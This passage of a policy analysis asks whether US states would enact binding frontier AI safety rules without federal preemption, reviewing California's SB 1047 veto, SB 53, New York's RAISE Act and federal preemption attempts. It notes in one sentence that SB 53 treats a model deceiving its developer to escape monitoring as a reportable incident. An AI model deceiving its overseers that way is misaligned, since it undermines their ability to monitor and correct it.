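# Would US states enact substantive frontier AI safety mandates if Congress did not preempt them?

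## What the question asks and the background it needs

Both Congress and the states can regulate artificial intelligence, and so far the states have done far more. Just Security counts nearly 100 measures across 38 states. Most of these don't address catastrophic risk, but three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. State laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts with a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

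Congress has passed nothing comparable. The White House and some members of Congress have spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to stop states from regulating AI. Several of their proposals amount to a preemption trade, in which Congress displaces state AI laws and enacts federal AI rules in return.

### Why a trade needs a baseline

People who want to reduce catastrophic risk disagree about whether to accept such a trade, and much of the disagreement is about what states would do without preemption. Accepting it means giving up the three statutes already on the books and whatever else states would have enacted and enforced while Congress kept them out (the no-preemption baseline). If that baseline is a few more disclosure laws like California's, a federal disclosure law backed by a federal agency would sacrifice almost nothing and may well be an improvement. If states would have gone on to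 require that models pass independent tests, the same federal law would be a bad trade.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, discusses the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft that would suspend state regulation of AI development for three years. He considers its federal framework the best anyone has introduced, and he would accept replacing each existing state rule on transparency, audits and incident reports with a federal equivalent. But he opposes the draft as written, chiefly because it would block the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As the risks become harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026.

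Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, an essay from before the 2026 midterm elections, starts from nearly the opposite forecast. He argues that as voters come to care about AI, they will care about jobs and children, and politicians will write laws on those subjects that do nothing for frontier safety. He also expects safety advocates' larger allies to drop the safety clauses whenever a deal requires it. On this view, safety advocates' bargaining power will decline, and they should make a deal before it does. Leicht is writing about AI politics as a whole and says little about state legislatures, but his argument implies that without preemption, states would add little to the disclosure laws that already exist.

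Neither author tests the forecast against what state legislatures and governors have done with strong bills, so the disagreement is still open to evidence.

The same discipline applies to anyone who rejects a state law in the hope of a better federal one. A Lawfare essay defending state frontier bills argues that this makes sense only for critics who can describe the better law and have reason to think Congress will offer it. Another Lawfare essay holds that states are the wrong level of government to decide how much AI risk the country should run. No finding about what states would do without preemption can answer that objection. Someone who accepts it might want preemption most if states were about to legislate heavily.

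The baseline also allows for Congress to pass federal rules that leave stricter state laws standing. Such rules might still lead states to do less, because federal inaction has been one of their main reasons for acting. Supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, argued that California should put up guardrails if Congress was not going to (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *The State of State AI Law*, 2025).

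### A ladder of state rules

State bills on frontier AI draw on a small stock of duties. They form a rough ladder, with the least constraining at the bottom.

1. Publish a safety framework, meaning the developer's own document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The New York and Illinois laws do the same, according to DLA Piper (2026).
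2. Report incidents. In Illinois, large developers must tell the state's emergency agency and its attorney general about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains. Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is the standard example of such an incident.
3. Submit to an audit. Illinois was the first state to require this, in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.
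4. Meet a standard that the state sets. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". The statute and the courts, and not the company's own document, would have settled what counted as failure.
5. Withhold an unsafe model. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, barred a developer from deploying a model in the state if that created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
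6. Shut down on order. SB 1047 went part of the way, with a duty to build a "full shutdown" capability into models. A power for officials to order the shutdown goes further, and Newsom proposed shutdown powers in 2026.

The examples on the three lower rungs are law. Those on the upper three come from a vetoed bill, a clause that New York later dropped, and a proposal.

In this question, a substantive mandate is a duty to meet a standard that the law itself sets. A duty to publish a framework does not qualify, even if the company must follow what it publishes, because the company decides what the framework contains. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and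 Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that Illinois encourages developers to match industry best practice in the reports that accompany new models but does not require it.

Audits are the borderline case. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly treats the Illinois duty as a step from transparency to independent verification, but much depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework, or judge whether those promises were good enough. Illinois requires a compliance audit, which is mostly the first kind, and a framework as thin as xAI's would give the auditor few commitments to check.

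The act's wording adds little detail. It requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and Bullock notes that it gives no agency explicit power to write rules defining that phrase. The developer also pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

So an audit duty is substantive only to the extent that the auditor applies a standard the developer did not write, and the Illinois duty looks at most partly substantive. That could change if an auditing profession gives "best practices" real content by 2028, because developers would then face an outside standard. A legislature can also write the standard into the statute. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), government-licensed private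 bodies called independent verification organizations would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

### Where a state bill can die or weaken

A state bill normally has to clear one or more committees, a floor vote in each chamber, and then the governor. It can fail at any of these points, or pass them all with its scope reduced.

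California legislators weakened SB 53 before Governor Newsom received it. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists amendments that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Developers would also no longer have to publish risk assessments of the models they use internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. A governor's signature on a modest bill is therefore weak evidence of how strong a bill that governor would have signed.

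Governors can veto a bill outright. New York's governor can also use a chapter amendment, which means signing a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. After the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of December to negotiate over it.

Even a signed law may change or go unenforced. Most of the Illinois law takes effect only in January 2027, and the audits start a year later, which leaves time for amendments, lawsuits or neglect. Proposed, enacted and enforced duties are worth very different amounts to someone weighing a trade.

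### What preemption is

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also find implied preemption, either because the two laws conflict or because federal regulation is so pervasive that it occupies a whole field. Even when federal law occupies a field, that field tends to be narrower than the technology being regulated. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where courts read the Atomic Energy Act to bar state laws on the construction and operation of plants but left in place many other state laws about those plants.

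A preemption clause can be a ceiling, which bars states from going further than federal law, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws. The difference is close to decisive for anyone weighing a trade that includes preemption, because a floor would leave stricter state laws in place, and those are the most valuable part of the baseline.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that when Congress has preempted state law, it has usually supplied a substantive federal rule in its place. One deregulatory exception is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines, but only their "rates, routes, or services", while federal regulation also shrank. Jung (2026), who wants federal oversight of AI, writes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only Congress, not the president, has the authority for broad preemption.

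### The federal attempts so far

- May to July 2025: The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws, inside a budget bill. Senators reworked it into a "temporary pause" of five years with strings attached to broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored that compromise and then turned against it, as the Center for American Progress (2025) recounts. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.
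- November 2025: Republicans in Congress again circulated preemption language, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported at the time, and tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. That attempt fell apart too. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to "look for other places" for it, according to The New Republic.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds.
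- March 20, 2026: The White House published a legislative framework that called on Congress to preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". The essay *The Federal AI Policy Framework* objected that this would override state laws where they matter most and put essentially nothing in their place.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered that day.
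- July 1, 2026: The Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which existing federal law would impliedly preempt some state AI laws.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to committee, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.

Rules on subjects other than frontier safety are also being offered in exchange for preemption. In June 2026, Trump administration officials were gauging support for a package covering children's online safety and digital likeness, according to *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026).

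Congress had not passed a preemption statute by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of executive action that no statute backed, and reports that Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard. Democrats will take control of the House in January. In late November, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to put safeguards on AI quickly. Unless it goes through the special budget procedure, a preemption bill must survive a Senate filibuster. By Bullock's count, that required the support of seven Democratic senators in late 2025.

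### Reading a record made under threat

States have therefore been legislating without preemption the whole time, and their record from 2024 to 2026 is the best available guide to the baseline. It is imperfect because from May 2025 onward every legislator who sponsored a frontier bill knew that Congress might preempt it, and from December the sponsor's state also risked a lawsuit and the loss of federal money.

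Colorado's experience suggests that federal pressure can lead states to weaken their AI laws. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the state's AI Act, a 2024 law on algorithmic bias. Two weeks later the Justice Department intervened against the state, and Jung reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. On May 14, before any court had decided the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement based on notices. But the original act did not concern catastrophic risk, and it was controversial in its own right, so the federal pressure may only have sped up a change the state would have made anyway.

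The threat of preemption may also have encouraged states to act quickly. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that after the moratorium collapsed, state legislators believed they had a limited time to shape AI governance for the whole country. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning.

The order of events is weak evidence that the threat of federal preemption is not the main thing holding states back. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before the first federal attempt to preempt state laws, so the threat cannot explain the earliest defeat of a substantive mandate. Illinois enacted its audit duty seven months after the executive order, when the threat was about as strong as it has been. But these are only two cases, and AI changed so much between them that nobody can cleanly separate the effect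 of the threat from the effect of the technology. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, and Bullock credits it with a remarkable shift in the policy debate.

Different kinds of evidence inform different parts of the baseline. The histories of individual bills show which clauses were removed and at what stage, which is the closest available evidence of how strict a law a state would accept. Comparing states helps to show whether that limit comes from one governor or from state politics generally, but the three enacted laws have nearly identical transparency provisions, so they are hardly independent cases. Governors' responses to the AI incidents of 2026 are evidence of how a shock affects policy, though most of those responses were proposals. Industry spending, elections and polls help to predict what future legislatures will be willing to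 pass, but not the specific provisions they would write. Court rulings and the capacity of state agencies are evidence about enforcement, which could be weak enough that even a strong mandate changes very little about what a developer does.

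## California's 2024 veto and 2025 disclosure law

In two successive years, California's legislature sent Governor Newsom a frontier AI bill written by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 had provisions on every rung of the ladder, while SB 53 stops at the second. The difference between the bills roughly shows what Newsom would not accept, though much else changed in that year, including the models and the threat of preemption by Congress.

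### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data) could also have counted as a developer. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

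The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms":

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms. This is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and it means doing what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Each developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol resembled today's safety frameworks, except that its protections had to be good enough to satisfy the duty of care. A cursory protocol like xAI's framework would probably have broken the law. A court judging a developer's care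 would have considered the protocol's quality, whether the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The comparison with competitors would have put pressure on developers with weaker protocols without any official having to write a technical standard.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it in-house for much beyond training and evaluation. The bill therefore reached the fifth rung of the ladder as well as the fourth.

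The shutdown capability had to cover training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people downloaded and ran themselves. The developer had to describe when it would use the capability. Officials could not order a shutdown, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

From 2026, each developer would have needed an annual independent audit of its compliance with all of these duties, including reasonable care. Auditors would have had to follow binding rules issued by the state's Government Operations Agency and approved by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. That makes the audit duty substantive, which the later Illinois one mostly isn't. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had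 to check who their customers were.

Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules, though employees who suffered retaliation for whistleblowing could ask a court for an injunction. The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could also seek damages and injunctions.

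### Amendments, votes and lobbying

Wiener conceded a good deal before the bill reached Newsom. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions. The most important concessions came in mid-August 2024. Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false certifications. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. He also removed civil penalties for violations that had not yet endangered anyone, and the bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies. A few changes made the bill stricter by requiring companies to publish their protocols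 and audit reports, with redactions, and by making the state's rules for auditors binding.

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition grew even as the bill became weaker, presumably because lobbying had intensified.

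Most of the large AI companies opposed SB 1047. ThePrint reported that OpenAI argued regulation belonged to the federal government, and that Meta warned the bill would make California unattractive for AI development. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), a notice to Assembly members on behalf of a business coalition, argued that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and asked Newsom to veto it. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) reported that a group of technology and business organizations, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the R Street Institute, also asked for a veto, and noted that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill.

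Some of the opposition came from Newsom's own party in Washington. In a letter to the Assembly speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still found substantial problems with its "underlying construct".

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The other two sponsoring organizations were Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Elon Musk also said that California should pass the bill, even though it would have covered his own company, according to *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*.

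Anthropic took a position in between. It had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he adopted many of its suggestions. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It expected that companies like itself could comply. Its remaining worries were mostly that the audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions would allow enforcement before any harm had occurred. Because the bill would have regulated Anthropic, the letter is decent evidence that the amended mandates were workable, but weaker evidence of their cost to competitors with less developed safety programs.

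### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He had a point, since a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the bill even if the agency had adjusted the computing threshold. But such a gap is normally a reason to extend a law, and Newsom did not propose an extension. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

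Newsom also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This criticism suits a law on automated hiring, for example, better than one on catastrophic risk, because a general-purpose model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if most of its users are drafting emails. The duty of care also covered only critical harms, so basic functions would rarely have triggered it. But developers would have had to pay the fixed costs of protocols, records and audits for every covered model, whatever its uses.

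Newsom also argued that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and cited work under way at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and in his own agencies. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped write it. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because experts can help write a bill before anyone has good evidence. A better answer is that the bill required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the federal institute's guidance, which would have given California a way to use the evidence Newsom was waiting for.

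Concern for the industry underlay Newsom's objections. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed its failure to the power of a wealthy industry that wanted to avoid regulation. Calvin argued that the veto was a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

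In the same message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also rejected the view, common among the bill's opponents, that states should leave the subject to the federal government, and acknowledged that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. Wiener welcomed these statements but said he wished the governor had raised his criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

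### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on June 17, 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it supplied the reasoning for the 2025 disclosure bill.

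They argued for transparency first because outsiders, including governments, knew so little about what developers were doing. In a 2024 index of openness, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for information about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for information about their models' effects after release. Knowing more about developers' safety practices would help officials decide whether further rules were necessary. Disclosure would cost companies fairly little, since they already produced much of the information for their own use.

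Bommasani and colleagues concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that companies' claims need independent checks. Their main historical example was the tobacco industry, which hid its own research on the harms of smoking and lobbied to keep the first federal warning label, in 1966, to a single mild line. Weak federal rules then preempted stronger state ones. The group recommended third-party assessment, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, a system for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections.

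They also reviewed what had happened since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Evidence that models could help novices with weapons of mass destruction had grown in the three months between the report's draft and final version. In 2024 Newsom had said the question was unsettled, and his own advisers were now reporting that the risks looked more serious.

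### What SB 53 kept, dropped and added

Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a bill to enact the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*). The bill enacted many of them, but not the independent checks. SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) compares with its predecessor as follows.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
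|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow a protocol with protections that amount to reasonable care | Publish and follow a framework describing the developer's own approach to ten topics |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Audit | Yearly, under binding state rules | None |
| Legal standard of safety | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | None |
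| Withholding a model | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt its models | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Who can sue a developer over safety duties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 53 dropped every duty above the second rung. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, instead of undergoing the audit that SB 1047 required. It must also describe how it reviews its precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model, but SB 53 does not prohibit releasing an unsafe one, as SB 1047 did. Due care appears only in the opening findings, where legislators observed that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking it. SB 53 also omits the identity checks on cloud customers and the Board of Frontier Models.

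Even the duties that SB 53 kept from SB 1047 are narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, when it is of little use for prevention. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its new provisions cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The protection may have survived partly because nobody powerful fought it. LAist reported in 2024 that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters against SB 1047.

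SB 53 also goes beyond SB 1047 in some ways. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. Incidents now include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attorney general can also seek a penalty for a missing document or a broken commitment before anyone has been hurt, which SB 1047's main penalty did not allow.

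Two of the new clauses in SB 53 matter for a preemption trade. The first overrides later local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, much as Congress proposes to override state rules. The second lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's. California would give up little under a federal reporting law of the same strength, and that law could remove duplicate paperwork without preempting state law.

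### Was disclosure the right place to start?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed SB 53 as a first step but argued that it would make a woefully inadequate federal standard. Its main criticism is that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's safety framework. A company could comply by publishing a framework that admits the company does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. If a developer discovered a serious catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

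The 2025 law requires a large developer to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. The law also bans misleading statements, so a negligent company must describe its practices honestly. This has some value because investors, journalists and customers can read the document. But Anthropic had warned a year earlier that disclosure alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

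There is still a reasonable case for starting with disclosure rules. Nobody had settled what good safety practice was in 2025, and writing a bad standard into law could have been worse than having none. Rules that force companies to publish what they do create a record that lawmakers can use to write a later standard, and they make it easier to see which companies fall behind. Despite its warning, Anthropic thought detailed prescriptive rules would make more sense once practice had matured, perhaps in two or three years. Counting from August 2024, that is between summer 2026 and summer 2027, so this argument for waiting largely no longer applies.

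The working group's own history of the internet is also a reason not to wait long. Researchers had warned about weak computer security since the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines in a day. Officials dealt with the incident but left the underlying design alone, and its flaws became hard to remove. Disclosure is a good first step if stronger requirements follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that states are better placed than Congress to add them, because California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise SB 53 fairly easily, while a weak federal law could stand for decades.

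### Why Newsom signed one bill and not the other

Taken at his word, Newsom objected to the design of SB 1047 and would have signed a better-designed mandate. A less charitable reading is that he would have vetoed any binding safety standard, and that criticizing the bill's design was a polite way to refuse.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it repeats the features he had criticized, which fits poorly with the first reading. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the vetoed bill, and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. It takes no account of whether a model handles sensitive data or makes critical decisions. Legislators wrote in its findings that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law, which is close to the gap that Newsom had said would mislead the public.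 By his own advisers' account, the evidence of danger had also become stronger over the year, yet the duties in the bill had become much lighter. If lack of evidence had been the real obstacle to a mandate, one would expect the duties to have become at least somewhat heavier.

A defender of Newsom can reply that training compute is a crude threshold, but that using it to decide who must publish a document is a smaller mistake than using it to decide who faces damages. That is a fair reply, and it means the two decisions can't settle what his motives were. But a defender who makes it concedes that the weight of the duties mattered at least as much as the design of the threshold.

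Many of the bill's opponents would probably also have opposed a differently drafted duty of care, judging by their response to the August amendments. Those amendments addressed many specific complaints and mostly won over Anthropic, but the main business groups still wanted a veto and said the bill was beyond repair. Newsom's silence during the session is weaker evidence, because governors often avoid commenting on bills that haven't reached them yet.

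In 2024 and 2025, Newsom seems to have been unwilling to impose a legal standard of safety on California's leading industry. He would probably have rejected a tidier version of SB 1047 too, though we can't be sure because the legislature never sent him one. But this doesn't show that he opposed binding standards on principle. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and in 2026 he proposed mandatory standards himself.

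### Where the obstacle was

The Assembly vote may be the most important fact in this history for predicting what states would do without preemption. Majorities in both chambers passed a bill with a duty of care, a ban on releasing unsafe models and a substantive audit requirement, in the state with the most to lose if AI companies moved away, but the governor vetoed it. So the absence of such laws in 2025 does not by itself show that state legislatures are unwilling to pass them.

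The vote may overstate support for the bill, however. Some legislators could have backed it expecting Newsom to veto it, which would have let them please voters worried about AI without answering for the law's effects. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the 54 needed. The veto also shaped what the legislature tried next. The following year, the legislator who wrote the bill introduced another that set no legal standard of safety.

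California alone is not enough evidence to tell whether the obstacle was Newsom himself or the position he was in. Any governor of California has to worry about losing the industry, and one with national ambitions has further reasons to keep wealthy technology donors friendly. Other governors have less at stake, because a developer can't escape a New York or Illinois law by moving its headquarters if the law applies to models offered in the state. If those governors also removed legal safety standards from the bills that reached them, the obstacle would extend beyond California.

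## New York's RAISE Act before and after the governor's amendments

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act with a substantive safety mandate, a ban on releasing frontier models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to replace almost all of its text with language close to California's SB 53. They did so in March 2026. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not include the ban.

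### What the legislature passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by both chambers on June 12, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a smaller model made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) at a computing cost above $5 million. The bill had no revenue threshold, so it would have applied to a well-funded start-up with no revenue.

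Before the governor's amendments, the RAISE Act set a legal standard of safety in two sentences. One required a developer to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. The other prohibited deployment if it would create such a risk. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by the same kinds of weapons or unsupervised criminal conduct by models that SB 1047 covered. Deployment included a company's own use of a model for almost anything beyond training and testing. A court, rather than the developer, would have decided which risks were unreasonable.

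Most of the other duties concerned disclosure. Developers had to publish a safety and security protocol, keep detailed test records, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, calls it "centrally a transparency bill", which is fair judging by the number of clauses. But the protocol had to describe "reasonable protections", a standard much like SB 1047's.

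The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have set about the same caps for the cheapest model it covered, but its caps would have risen with the cost of training, while New York's were fixed. For a leading developer, an injunction against a release would have been a much bigger threat than the fine.

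The legislature had already weakened the bill before it voted. An earlier version, which Open States dates to June 3, required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Under that New York State Senate text, the auditor would have checked compliance with all of the main duties, including the ban, so the audit would have been more substantive than the one Illinois enacted a year later. Six days later, a new version dropped the audit and the whistleblower clauses and made developers responsible for fewer of the harms that other people cause with their models.

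When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill, which he sponsored with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, he named outside review and whistleblower protection among four basic aims, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). His office said that New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section, but that doesn't explain the removal of the audit requirement.

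### How chapter amendments work

Hochul narrowed the bill through a chapter amendment, which takes five steps:

1. Both chambers pass the bill but don't immediately deliver it to the governor. The RAISE Act reached Hochul on December 9, almost six months after passage.
2. Delivery starts a clock. The governor then has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, or 30 if the legislature is out of session.
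3. Before the deadline, the governor's office tells the sponsors and legislative leaders what it wants changed, and they negotiate.
4. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues a memo that records the agreement. Hochul did this on December 19.
5. In the next session, the sponsors introduce a second bill containing the changes. Both chambers pass it and the governor signs it.

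AI Law Wiki records that Gounardes introduced the RAISE amendment on January 8, 2026. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 on January 28, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The procedure was ordinary. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) pairs several 2025 laws with 2026 laws that amend them, including one that requires local social services to provide luggage for children in foster care.

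Hochul had leverage because she could veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. New York's legislature last overrode a veto in 2006. Sponsors who refused a deal would probably have had to pass the bill again the following year and send it to her again. Newsom had the same advantage in California, but by the time SB 1047 reached him he could only accept or reject all of it, while Hochul could remove the clauses she disliked and still sign the bill.

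In theory, legislators also have some leverage. Once the governor has signed a bill, the original text is law, and they could decline to pass the amendment. But that would antagonize a governor whose signature they need for every later bill. The system depends on a surprising amount of trust. The original RAISE Act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law, but it was March 27 before Hochul signed the amendment postponing it. On paper, New York therefore seems to have had a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous frontier models for about a week, although both chambers had already voted to repeal it.

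The practice also makes the votes hard to interpret. The Senate's 58 to 1 vote for the amendment is poor evidence that senators disliked the ban, because they were keeping an agreement their leaders had made.

### What the deal removed

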